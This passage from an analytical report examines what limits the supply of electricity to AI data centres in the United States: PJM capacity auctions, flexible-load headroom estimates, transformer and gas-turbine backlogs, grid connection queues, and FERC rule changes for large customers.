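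Utilities increasingly demand guarantees from developers because they fear building a substation or power plant for a data centre that never opens. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh says utilities are asking developers for more money up front for this reason, in Osmonbekov (2026), *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. The guarantee may be a cash deposit, a contract to pay for power whether or not the site uses it, or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the developer does not. The data centre company Switch arranged a letter-of-credit facility worth several billion dollars in 2026 for such obligations, according to Ontiveros and colleagues.

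With these guarantees, a utility can order a transformer now instead of waiting for the developer's final decision, so a 128-week wait begins several months earlier. Deposits also discourage speculative requests that slow the queue. But if every utility orders sooner, that only lengthens the factory's backlog.

### PJM's capacity auctions as a test of higher prices

Money has not readily produced new power plants even on the grid run by PJM, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power plant owners in advance to be available in a future year. Customers who agree to cut their consumption can also sell in the auctions. Accepted sellers normally all get the same price, but weak transmission lines can raise the price in one zone. PJM counts each plant at its accredited capacity, which is its maximum output reduced to account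 for the chance that it fails, or lacks wind or sun, when the system is under most strain.

The price rose about elevenfold between the auction for 2024/25 and the latest one. The figures below come from PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024), *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) and *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), and from a PJM auction announcement (2025). Each delivery year runs from June to May.

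| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | New plants and upgrades bought | Result against PJM's reliability target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 329 MW (new plants only) | reserve 5.7 percentage points above target |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 864 MW | reserve 0.7 percentage points above target |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (price cap) | 2,669 MW | 139 MW above |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (price cap) | 774 MW | 6,517 MW short |
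| 2028/29 | $325.00 (price cap) | 525 MW | 6,831 MW short |

PJM changed its accreditation method for 2025/26, so the megawatt figures in the first row are not strictly comparable with the rest. It first reported the 2027/28 shortfall as 6,623 MW, before subtracting about 106 MW of demand from customers who had agreed to use less when prices were high.

In the four auctions since prices jumped, PJM bought about 4.8 GW of capacity from new plants and upgrades, while its forecast of peak demand rose by about 15 GW. The auction for 2027/28 was the first to miss the reliability requirement since PJM created the system in 2007, according to a PJM summary. The requirement is meant to keep the system from running short more than once in ten years. PJM will now operate with thinner reserves and a greater risk of shortages, though blackouts will not necessarily follow.

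Higher prices kept some old power plants open. In the year after the first price jump, owners cancelled plans to retire 17 generating units with about 1,100 MW of capacity rights. The gain came quickly because the plants already existed.

Most of the extra money, however, went to plants that would have run anyway. The capacity PJM bought was worth $2.2 billion at auction prices for 2024/25 and $16.4 billion for 2028/29. Customers did not pay the whole difference, since some have long-term contracts or own their plants. In the latest auction, PJM bought about 3,700 MW more than the year before, mainly because it counted a larger share of plants' output and owners left fewer plants out of the auction, rather than because of new construction.

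Customers also did not offer to cut their use by more at this price. The reductions they offered, before accreditation, fell from 8,020 MW for 2026/27 to 7,938 MW for 2027/28 and 7,714 MW for 2028/29. Howland's *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026) quotes Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy, who concluded that the system produces neither new capacity nor lower demand, "the two things we need the most".

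Defenders of markets can reasonably reply that PJM capped the price. PJM accepts that a cap can reduce investment, and its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* raises problems with keeping it. PJM reran the 2028/29 auction without the cap, using the same offers. The price rose to $554.72 across most of the region, and the total value of the capacity bought rose by $13.3 billion. The higher price brought in only 77 MW more, because sellers had not offered any more year-round capacity at any price. PJM cautions that owners might have made different offers if they had known there would be no cap, and investors who expected high prices to last might have started more plants.

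The auctions' timing is a stronger reason not to read too much into them. PJM normally holds them more than three years before the delivery year, but it held the one for 2025/26 only about 10 months ahead, and the latest about 23 months ahead. Nobody can develop a gas plant in that time at any price, so the results are weak evidence of how many plants a high price would bring by 2031. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) also argues that the capacity market is badly designed, and that errors in PJM's model of its own system cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. If this is right, a different market might get more capacity for the same money.

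Approval to connect is also no longer the main obstacle to new power plants in PJM. Ontiveros and colleagues report that about 57 GW of proposed plants have finished their grid studies and have either signed connection agreements or been offered them. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects with fully signed agreements, largely because of permits, equipment delays and financing. A higher auction price would help with financing.

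To get power plants built, PJM wants to offer contracts of up to 15 years at a weighted average of no more than $555 per megawatt per day, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). A plant paid that much for 15 years would receive about $3 million per megawatt. Such a contract would be a much safer basis for a loan than an auction price that changes every year. PJM intends to charge the cost to the electricity suppliers that serve the large new users.

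A dispute over who pays has already delayed the plan. PJM meant to take offers from 30 September 2026, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power markets, approved the plan only in part. Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026) traces the delay to concerns about how PJM would divide the cost. PJM now hopes to open bidding in March 2027, about five months later than planned.

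In the meantime, the shortfall may shrink without any new plants. PJM's target depends on how many data centres utilities expect, and utilities have lowered their forecasts. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM may need to buy as little as 630 MW under the plan instead of 6,800 MW, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). State consumer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast, because they feared billions of dollars in unnecessary costs, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026). PJM kept to its schedule, and the results for 2029/30 are due on 22 December 2026.

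### How much room flexible data centres could find

The best evidence that a contract can free up a large amount of power quickly is *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 study from Duke University's Nicholas Institute by Tyler Norris and colleagues. It estimates how much new demand American grids could take if the new customers agreed to occasional cuts, and is the source of the 76 GW figure Ostrovsky relied on.

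Norris and colleagues applied the method of the 40-hour example to the 22 largest grid areas, which serve 95% of American load. They treated each area's past peak as the level that planners are already prepared to serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour of demand and cut it back whenever the total would have passed that level. They raised the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the energy it could use in a year. Utility Dive reports that the grid areas could take 76 GW of new load with cuts of 0.25% and 126 GW with cuts of 1%. At 0.5% the total is nearly 100 GW, of which S&P Global lists 18 GW on PJM's grid, 15 GW on MISO's Midcontinent grid and 10 GW in Texas.

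By this estimate, existing plants could supply nearly all of the 100 GW that Ostrovsky projected for 2030 if each site lost the equivalent of about two days' full operation a year.

Total cuts rise faster than the flexible load that causes them. Increasing that load from 76 GW to 126 GW raises cuts from about 1.7 TWh a year to 11 TWh. The last 50 GW therefore causes cuts equal to about 2% of its own potential consumption, more than eight times the rate for the first 76 GW. Early developers would face relatively few cuts, but later ones would have to accept more frequent cuts or impose them on everybody.

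The Nicholas Institute calls the result a first-order estimate. It compares total demand with total supply in each area, but does not check whether the lines can carry the power to a particular site. A data centre in northern Virginia gets no benefit from spare capacity at the other end of PJM's territory. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (2026) addresses this weakness with a national model that simulates power plants, storage and transmission between regions hour by hour. The paper notes that earlier studies put new customers wherever the grid has room, whereas developers also consider land, water, fibre-optic cable and workers. It treats even its own estimates as upper limits, because the model omits some constraints.

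Some of the 18 GW that Norris and colleagues estimated is also no longer available. They assumed that the grid could comfortably serve its existing peak, but PJM no longer meets its own standard for the peak it expects in 2028/29. New factories, electric cars and electric heating will use part of the rest.

Even so, flexible data centres could in theory eliminate PJM's whole shortfall. PJM sets its capacity target at 0.94 times forecast peak demand, so a gap of 6,831 MW in accredited capacity corresponds to about 7.3 GW of peak demand. If data centres expected to use 7.3 GW at the peak agreed to switch off whenever supplies ran short, PJM could exclude their demand from its peak forecast and meet its target with existing plants. Building 6,831 MW of new capacity would take at least four years.

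Data centres can cut their draw from the grid by running on-site generators, moving work to other sites or reducing operations, according to the American Public Power Association. Batteries can also cover a few hours. The choice matters most for sites without backup generators, such as Meta's Prometheus, where a long cut leaves chips idle. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) divides a data centre's load into work that must run, work that can wait and work that the operator can drop, and finds that the value of flexibility depends on the local grid. Delaying a training run until midnight helps a grid that runs short in the early evening but does little in a cold spell that lasts for days.

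Small trials have gone well. In Phoenix in 2025, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 GPUs by a quarter for three hours. In September 2026, Emerald AI joined Google, Nvidia and several power companies and grid operators in an alliance to get flexible data centres connected sooner. But a 256-GPU cluster draws a few hundred kilowatts at most, and a grid operator needs to be sure that demand will fall by a gigawatt on a few minutes' notice.

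The rules are the harder obstacle. PJM proposed that new sites above 50 MW lose power first in a shortage unless they brought their own generation (Tom's Hardware, *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*). FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate between customers (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The following month, PJM proposed to study new power plants and new large customers in a single one-year review, while other grid operators filed proposals on flexible demand and on customers who bring their own capacity (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

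Texas is further ahead, partly because FERC has little authority over its main grid. Since July 2026 ERCOT has had a category for large customers who can reduce their draw on command. These customers don't need their own power plants and can connect at full size. When lines are overloaded, ERCOT can cut a customer's draw in real time, for instance from 150 MW to 100 MW. The restriction loosens as new lines open and ends on a date set in advance.

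## How fast transformers, substations and power lines can be added

A data centre that agrees to switch off at peak hours can connect without waiting for a new power plant, but it still needs a substation and often a new line. The equipment has become much slower to get. Average lead times for transformers rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. The firm's survey for the second quarter of 2025 found averages of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up transformers that power plants need, according to Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*.

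### How a factory builds a large transformer

A large power transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes, and the factory usually designs it for a single buyer. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers design the machine around the buyer's specification, which sets the voltages, power rating, losses, noise and size. The buyer approves the drawings, and the factory orders steel, copper and the parts it doesn't make itself.
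2. Machines cut electrical steel into sheets about 0.3 mm thick, and workers stack thousands of them into a core. The thin, insulated sheets block currents that would circulate in a solid block of steel and waste energy as heat.
3. Workers wind paper-wrapped copper into coils, guiding it by hand and fitting spacers so that oil can flow between the turns. One large coil can take weeks.
4. They lower the coils over the core, connect them, and heat the assembly in a vacuum oven, typically for several days. New paper insulation holds several per cent of water by weight, and the oven brings that down to around half a per cent.
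5. They put the assembly in a steel tank, pump out the air and fill the tank with oil, which insulates the coils and carries heat away.
6. Test engineers apply voltages well above the normal working level, including simulated lightning strikes, and measure losses and heating. If the insulation fails, the factory may have to take the machine apart and rewind a coil.

A crew then drains the oil, ships the machine, often on a special railway wagon, and refills it at the substation.

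Winding the coils is the hardest step in transformer manufacturing to expand. Large coils vary too much between orders for much automation, so making more of them requires more trained winders. Drying can't go much faster, because water leaves the thick layers of paper insulation slowly and too much heat damages the paper. A manufacturer can dry and test more transformers at once by adding ovens and test bays, but that usually requires a bigger building.

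Still, buyers probably spend most of the 128 weeks waiting in a queue. In 2021 the average order took about 50 weeks, including design, materials, manufacture and any queue. If the work takes no longer today, a buyer in 2025 spent about 78 weeks waiting for a place in the factory's schedule. Someone who takes over another buyer's slot can skip most of those 78 weeks but none of the other 50. Some firms now pay a premium for production slots before they have chosen a site, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints*.

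### Step-up, substation and pad-mounted units

Transformer shortages differ considerably by type. Every large new power plant needs at least one step-up transformer, so demand comes from solar farms, batteries and gas plants all over the country. Data centre developers who build their own plants join the same queue. A 1 GW campus also needs several power transformers at its substation. The pad-mounted transformers beside its buildings handle only a few megawatts each, so the campus would need about 400 of them at 2.5 MW each.

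Pad-mounted units are a type of distribution transformer, as are the cans on street poles. The United States has 60 to 80 million distribution transformers and only 4,900 to 6,799 large power transformers, according to a 2024 estimate from the government laboratory NREL, cited in roblh's *The Trouble with Transformers*. Factories can make distribution transformers in long production runs.

Wood Mackenzie's figures show the contrast:

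| Type | Demand growth, 2019–2025 | Price rise since 2019 | Average wait, second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up | 274% | 45% | 144 weeks |
| Substation power | 116% | 77% | 128 weeks |
| Pad-mounted | 34% for all distribution transformers | up to 95% for some distribution types | 46 weeks |

Demand grew by far the fastest for step-up transformers, yet their prices rose the least. If manufacturers sold each production slot to the highest bidder, these prices would probably have risen the most. Manufacturers seem to have let the queue lengthen, so a rich buyer may be able to pay extra for another customer's place.

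Wood Mackenzie estimated that supply in 2025 fell 30% short of demand for power transformers and 10% short for distribution transformers. It expects the shortage of three-phase pad-mounted units, the type that data centres use, to get worse because new factories and vehicle charging stations also use them. Those units will probably remain quicker to get than substation transformers, but developers still need to plan for them early.

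### What the 128-week average hides

Waits for large transformers vary too much for the average to be a good guide to any particular order. Chopra and Boucher found that they ranged from 80 to 210 weeks in 2024. PwC's figure of four years (208 weeks) for high-capacity units is near the top of that range, so it doesn't conflict with the average. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by a federal advisory council, also has a footnote on the discrepancy between a 210-week figure and another estimate.

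Quoted waits can also differ from actual ones. A manufacturer may add a safety margin to its quote, and a utility with a long-standing purchase agreement may get its transformer sooner than a new customer would.

Duplicate orders can also inflate quoted wait times. Suppose factories build 300 transformers a year and buyers need 600, so the wait is two years. If buyers reserve second slots at other factories for 200 of those transformers, total orders rise to 800 and the quoted wait rises to two years and eight months, though buyers still need only 600. The extra eight months disappear once buyers cancel the duplicates. Deposits discourage this, but a deposit on a transformer is tiny compared with the cost of a $30 billion campus, so AI developers have a strong reason to reserve more slots than they will use.

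The modelled shortage may overstate how many transformers buyers actually ordered. If they had ordered 100 power transformers for every 70 that arrived, the backlog would have grown by about 22 weeks of output in a year. But the average wait rose by only about 8 weeks between 2024 and the second quarter of 2025. Growth in output explains part of the difference. Some buyers probably also repaired old transformers or put off projects instead of ordering new ones.

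### New factories and the shortage to 2030

Higher prices have increased the supply of power transformers, but slowly. Demand grew 119% from 2019 to 2025, and supply in 2025 fell 30% short of it. If buyers got all the transformers they wanted in 2019, deliveries grew about 53% over the period, or a little over 7% a year, while prices rose 77%.

At the same pace, deliveries would reach the 2025 level of demand in 2030. But demand had been growing by about 14% a year. If it grows half as fast from now on, deliveries will have to double between 2025 and 2030 to meet demand, which requires growth of 15% a year.

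Manufacturers are trying to speed up. The table below lists the largest American projects with opening dates. Most of the details come from Power Magazine, and the latest budget for the Siemens plant comes from ESS News. *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) describes the Mississippi plant.

| Factory | Products | Investment | Production from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | large power transformers | $421 million | early 2027 |
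| Eaton, South Carolina | three-phase transformers | $340 million | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | large power transformers | $457 million | 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy, Gallman, Mississippi | units for roughly 10 to 160 MW | $528 million | 2029 |

American factories met only 20% of the country's demand for large power transformers in 2025, according to *Solving the Gridlock*, a study by the clean-energy research group RMI. Combined with Wood Mackenzie's 30% shortfall, that suggests imports met about half, though the two estimates may not cover exactly the same machines. On these figures, doubling American output would cut the shortfall to 10%, but only if imports held steady and demand stopped growing.

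A new factory can also take years to reach full production after it opens, so the Mississippi plant will add little before 2030. RMI expects extra shifts and production lines at existing factories to help sooner. These expansions can also be cheap. Power Magazine reports that Virginia Transformer is spending $40 million to raise output at its Georgia site by 70%, and Hitachi Energy is spending C$270 million to nearly triple its output of large units at Varennes, Quebec.

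The four new factories in the table will cost a total of about $1.75 billion, roughly 6% of the price of one 1 GW campus. AI companies could easily pay for a dozen more. Manufacturers hesitate to build more because a transformer factory can take decades to break even and because, as Chopra and Boucher point out, the shortage already gives them full order books and higher margins. Past busts have also made them cautious. A ten-year contract to buy a factory's output would address these worries better than a premium on one order.

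The US government gave the Energy Department $375 million in January 2026 for domestic supplies of grid equipment. In April it invoked the Defense Production Act, which allows federal purchases and loans, though RMI notes that funding for them will depend partly on Congress.

None of this is likely to end the shortage soon. A factory that an AI company agreed in early 2027 to fund would open around 2030 if it took as long as Hitachi's Mississippi plant. Gordon expects the shortage to last through 2030, RMI expects deficits until at least then, and the Johns Hopkins researchers Trapnell interviewed warn of acute shortages by that year. These forecasts are most likely to be wrong about demand, because developers may cancel many of the data centres and power plants they now plan.

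### Custom designs and other self-inflicted delays

Patrick Tarver, who runs a small transformer brokerage, Bolt Electrical, told Power Magazine that "there is not a shortage." He said he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings, for less than the big manufacturers charge. He thinks the real obstacle is utilities' purchasing rules, which keep unfamiliar suppliers from reaching the people who decide.

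Tarver profits if utilities believe him, but his claim has some support. His figure of 12 to 14 months is close to the average wait in 2021, so it is plausible for a factory with room in its schedule. RMI also finds that some countries have spare capacity despite the worldwide shortage, and that utilities' lists of preferred suppliers make it hard for new manufacturers to get approval.

But some buyers with few such rules have struggled too. An OpenAI manager told The Information in September 2025 that the company had almost considered assembling its own transformers. The same article mentions a transformer from China that had to be rebuilt for an American data centre, a problem that utilities' lists are meant to prevent. Buying from more suppliers would probably shorten some waits, but Tarver's offers don't show that he could supply the whole country.

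A surge in demand caused the jump in waiting times for transformers, and custom designs make it harder for factories to respond. RMI counts more than 80,000 types of transformer. Workers have to learn each new design, and a finished machine can't easily go to another buyer. Many people also blame customisation for the jump itself, but utilities were already ordering custom designs in 2021, when the average wait was 50 weeks.

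R Street Institute's *The Transformer Shortage Has a Washington Backstory* argues that federal policy gave manufacturers good reasons to hold off on investment. In January 2023, for example, the Energy Department proposed efficiency standards that would have pushed manufacturers to use a different core metal in most distribution transformers, and it softened them in April 2024. The proposal could well have delayed investment in small units, but it can't explain the waits for large power transformers, which the standards don't cover.

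Standard transformer designs would let a factory skip much of the engineering and buy parts in advance. If they raised output by 15% at every factory that supplies American buyers, deliveries would rise from 70% to about 80% of 2025 demand, closing a third of the shortfall. Utilities would have to agree on the designs first, and most transformers ordered in 2028 would arrive in 2030 or later. AI developers can move faster, because a company planning five campuses can order the same substation for each.

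Refurbished transformers are available sooner than new ones, but in smaller numbers. A workshop can rewind an old transformer and keep its core and tank, and ESS News reports that some buyers use refurbished units until new ones arrive. If large power transformers last 40 years on average, the NREL count implies that 120 to 170 retire each year. Many of these will be too worn or have the wrong voltage, and rewinding requires the same skilled winders as building new transformers.

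Solid-state transformers could remove more of the bottleneck eventually. They use electronics to raise the frequency of the current before it reaches the transformer core, which allows the core to be much smaller. The voltage a winding can handle is approximately

**V ≈ 4.44 × f × N × A × B**

where f is the frequency, N the number of turns, A the cross-section of the core and B the strength of the magnetic field in it. Raising the frequency from 60 to 10,000 cycles per second would let the cross-section shrink by a factor of about 167 if nothing else changed. In practice the saving is smaller, because core materials that work well at high frequencies carry weaker fields.

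These devices are suited to the equipment beside a data centre's buildings, where they can also supply the direct current that computers use. They are much less suited to the 345,000-volt side of a substation, because each electronic switch can withstand only a few thousand volts. Gordon recommends loans, grants and money for demonstrations, which suggests that the technology is still at an early stage. By 2030 it might ease the shortage of pad-mounted units, but it is unlikely to replace many substation transformers.

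### Substations and lines

A substation also needs circuit breakers and switchgear, and Wood Mackenzie found shortages of both. Since 2021, prices have risen by 47% for circuit breakers and 50% for medium-voltage switchgear. A developer who finds a transformer quickly may still have to wait for the breakers that protect it.

New transmission lines usually take longer than substations, because the utility has to settle a route and win approval from regulators and landowners. One of the better American results comes from Texas, where regulators ordered a large set of lines for wind power in 2008 and builders finished about 3,600 miles of them by early 2014, at a cost of nearly $7 billion. The lines can carry about 18.5 GW, so they cost less than $400 million per gigawatt. Before adjusting for inflation, that is a little over 1% of the cost of a 1 GW AI campus. An AI company could easily pay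 for lines like these, but it would still have to wait more than five years for them.

Utilities can add capacity to existing lines sooner than they can build new ones. They can hang higher-capacity wire on the same towers, or install sensors that show when cool or windy weather allows a line to carry more power. The Information reports that Google and Amazon are pushing for both. Utilities have known about these methods for years but had little reason to use them, because they earn their profits on large construction projects.

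### The stages of a connection request

Works in Progress describes a roughly similar process for connecting to every major American grid. The developer files a request, and engineers run a peak-load simulation and estimate the cost of any upgrades. Almost 40% of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point, when developers saw the estimate. If the developer goes ahead, the operator works out the physical connection and gives a second estimate. The two sides then sign an agreement and the utility starts building.

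The best statistics on waits for grid connections cover power plants. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months. Plants that opened that year had waited a median of 55 months from request to opening, so construction took perhaps 21 months after the agreement. By 2025 the total wait had reached five years, according to Berkeley Lab figures reported by Osmonbekov. Data centres go through a different queue, often run by the local utility, but the four-year wait assumed for the 1 GW campus is similar.

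When a project withdraws, it delays others because nobody builds the upgrades it would have paid for, and engineers may have to redo the studies of projects behind it in the queue. In one extreme case, a new study raised the upgrade bill of a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the wind farm was already running. Speculative requests make withdrawals more common. By October 2025, developers had asked to connect 143.5 GW of data centres to the main Texas grid, where total demand has never passed 86 GW.

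Works in Progress suggests auctioning places in a fast-track group of grid-connection studies. AI companies could pay openly for an earlier study, and developers with doubtful projects would be less likely to bid. An auction wouldn't speed up the studies, but engineers would waste less time on projects that nobody will build.

Faster studies save limited time if the utility orders equipment only after the study ends. Suppose a study takes 12 months and the transformer then takes 128 weeks to arrive. The total wait is almost three and a half years, only about half a year less than for a typical connection today. If the utility orders the transformer on the day of the request, it arrives after two and a half years. The study may still change the specification, even if a developer guarantees the order, so ordering early is much safer for standard designs that the utility can use elsewhere.

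### Federal rules for large customers in December 2026

On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators either to defend their rules for connecting large customers or to change them. It asked them to consider faster studies, fairer sharing of upgrade costs, data centres beside power plants, and new services for customers who can cut their demand. The orders did not themselves change any rules, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner in *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

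All six operators proposed changes between 13 and 19 November, after FERC extended its deadlines, according to an investment newsletter, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). FERC normally has 60 days to act on such filings, so its first decisions are likely in mid-January 2027, though it can restart the 60 days by asking for more information. Until then the old rules mostly apply. One exception is SPP, which runs the grid in much of the central United States and already has FERC's approval for a separate study process for very large customers.

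The proposals tackle delay in several ways:

- PJM's one-year study of power plants and large customers together would take about half as long as its present process. Customers who choose its faster, less secure services would have to cut their use within five minutes of an instruction. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after one failure and end it after a second.
- MISO would charge a non-refundable application fee of $250,000 and make customers pay for upgrades even if they never build the site. It also proposed a 120-day study in October for customers above 200 MW who bring new generation in the same zone, as Howland (2026) reports in *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*.
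- SPP would limit what the whole region pays towards a customer's upgrades to $500,000 per MW or $25 million, whichever is less. The second limit applies to any site above 50 MW, so a 1 GW campus would get at most $25 million.

The duty to pay for unused upgrades will probably deter more speculation than the fee. Filing ten requests would cost a developer $2.5 million in fees, which is very little for a company planning a $30 billion site, but the developer would also be liable for ten sets of upgrades.

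Some of the proposals would also stop customers from paying to keep their power. Gayed reports that customers without firm service would face automatic cuts when the wholesale price reached $25 per MWh in SPP, $100 in MISO, $200 in New York and $250 in New England. An AI site that brings in $10 billion a year per gigawatt and draws 70% of its capacity on average takes in about $1,600 per MWh, so its owner would pay far more than any of these prices to keep running. In SPP, $25 is close to an ordinary wholesale price, so a site there could lose power for much longer than the 22 hours a year that a 0.25% cut implies.

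### Abilene's missing lines

Transmission lines limit how far OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, can grow. Oracle's Larry Ellison said in January 2025 that the site could have as many as 20 buildings. Late that year, The Information reported that the grid could supply only eight until new lines opened, which people involved in the project expected to take several years.

The eight buildings need 1.2 GW, or 150 MW each. Twenty of the same size would need 3 GW, so the lack of lines blocks about 1.8 GW unless the developer finds another source of power. At $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt a year, that is $18 billion in lost revenue each year, more than twice what Texas spent on its wind-power network.

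Even the first eight buildings at Abilene took longer than hoped. Their developer, Crusoe, expected the full 1.2 GW by mid-2026, but Works in Progress still described the campus as under construction in late June. The largest site Epoch AI lists anywhere in the world is Colossus 2, at 1,246 MW, so Abilene remains far short of 3 GW.

OpenAI has looked for sites from Wisconsin to Michigan to get around the power limits at its existing ones, but the grids there also need a lot of work. The Information reports that two projects in Wisconsin, one from Microsoft and one from OpenAI, could require the state's main utility to double its capacity from 5.3 GW to about 11 GW by the end of the decade.

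## Gas turbines and power plants built at the data centre

A developer who cannot wait for new power lines can build a power plant beside the data centre. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Large gas turbines are the traditional choice because they generate the most electricity per unit of gas when paired with steam turbines. They also take longer to obtain than anything else an AI campus needs.

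### The queue for large turbines

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova of the United States had 116 GW under contract at the end of June 2026 (Turbomachinery Magazine, *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW*, 2026). Siemens Energy of Germany had a backlog of 69 GW, and Mitsubishi of Japan had 35 GW of large turbines on order (Jaffe, 2026). The companies may count reservations differently, so the totals are not strictly comparable.

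GE Vernova's backlog of gas turbine orders and reservations nearly doubled in the nine months to the end of March 2026. The company reported that it grew from 62 GW to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. It had reached 100 GW by the end of March, according to *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows* (Levin, 2026).

The company planned to reach an output of 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If it builds 20 GW in 2027 and 27 GW in 2029, it will finish the 116 GW in early 2031:

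| Period | Output | Left of the 116 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 GW | 106 GW |
| 2027 | 20 GW | 86 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 62 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW | 35 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 5 GW |
| First two months of 2031 | 5 GW | none |

Without the expansion, filling the same orders would take until spring 2032. The estimate agrees with *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026), which reported in July that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031.

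A buyer who joins the queue now waits longer. GE Vernova expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). At the planned output, it would fill those orders around the end of 2031.

All of this depends on the company meeting its targets. It shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of 12 GW a year. Shipments vary a lot between quarters, but at that rate 116 GW would take almost ten years to ship.

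Siemens Energy would need about three and a half years to build 69 GW if it built 20 GW a year. Mitsubishi would need the same time to build its 35 GW if it built 10 GW a year. ServerNews reports that Mitsubishi is upgrading its factories to meet demand from AI data centres.

### Firm orders and reservations

In June, firm orders made up 53 GW of GE Vernova's 116 GW. The other 63 GW were slot reservations, which are paid places in its factories' schedule. Customers turned 10 GW of reservations into firm orders during the quarter.

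At its planned output, GE Vernova could fill its firm orders by the end of 2028 if it built nothing else. The wait beyond that date depends on how many customers turn their reservations into orders. If a quarter of the reservations lapsed, the factories would finish the rest around August 2030, roughly half a year sooner than if none did.

Some customers may already be hesitating. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors on 28 October that orders and reservations had slowed, according to *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (Martucci, 2026). ServerNews reports that the company signed 52 GW of new agreements in the first nine months of the year. It signed at least 17 GW in the first quarter and 20 GW in the second, which leaves at most about 15 GW for the third.

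Higher prices are one possible reason. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. Buyers may also see little point in reserving a turbine for 2031 or later when they can get engines much sooner. But the queue is still growing, because even 15 GW in a quarter is about three times what the company builds in that time.

About a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers are data centre operators. That leaves many other buyers for AI companies to outbid, though the customer count doesn't show how many gigawatts each one ordered.

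### Casting and coating the blades

Mark Nelson of the consultancy Radiant Energy Group told Fortune that "only a few companies on Earth can make the highest efficiency turbines." The blades are a large part of the reason. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) identifies the blades and their ceramic cores as the scarcest parts of a turbine.

In a modern large turbine, the gas that reaches the first row of blades can be hotter than 1,500°C, which is above the melting point of the nickel alloy in the blades. They survive because cooler air flows through narrow channels inside them and a ceramic coating protects the surface. A foundry makes the most demanding blades roughly like this:

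1. Workers mould a fragile ceramic core in the shape of the air channels, then inject wax around it in the shape of the blade.
2. They dip the wax in ceramic slurry again and again to build up a shell, and melt the wax out.
3. They pour molten alloy into the shell in a vacuum furnace. A machine then lowers the mould out of the heat at a few millimetres a minute, so that the metal solidifies from one end as a single crystal. Ordinary metal contains many small crystals, and at high temperatures it tends to fail along the boundaries between them.
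4. Chemicals dissolve the core. Workers drill cooling holes through the surface and X-ray the blade for defects.
5. Another machine applies a metal layer that resists oxidation, followed by a ceramic layer that usually contains yttrium, a metal subject to Chinese export controls.

If the core shifts slightly during casting, one wall of the blade comes out too thin and inspectors scrap the blade. A foundry's output therefore depends on its reject rate as well as its furnaces. A foundry that casts 1,000 blades a month and rejects 300 could ship 14% more by cutting rejects to 200, without buying any equipment. A new foundry may scrap far more blades until its workers gain experience.

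Turbine makers also share suppliers with the aircraft industry, since a handful of foundries cast blades for both power plants and jet engines. A new casting line must pass long tests before its blades can go into a working turbine. A buyer who pays double can get blades that would have gone to someone else, but can't speed up the growth of the metal crystals that form them.

### Why turbine makers are wary of expanding

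GE Vernova has the money for new factories. It had $13.1 billion in cash in the middle of 2026, after returning more to shareholders in six months than in all of 2025. It had installed about 325 new machines in its existing turbine factories and expected to have about 400 by the end of the year. Strazik has said much of the extra capacity needed for 30 GW a year will fit on its existing sites.

Turbine makers have seen demand collapse before. American companies added more than 150 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2005, many of them financed with debt. Wholesale electricity prices fell, Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and lenders pulled out. Developers cancelled orders for turbines that had been scarce two years earlier.

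Orders weakened again in the 2010s as wind and solar power became cheaper. In late 2017, General Electric announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business, and Siemens announced about 6,900, most of them in its power division. Turbomachinery Magazine describes much of the past decade as a period of overcapacity.

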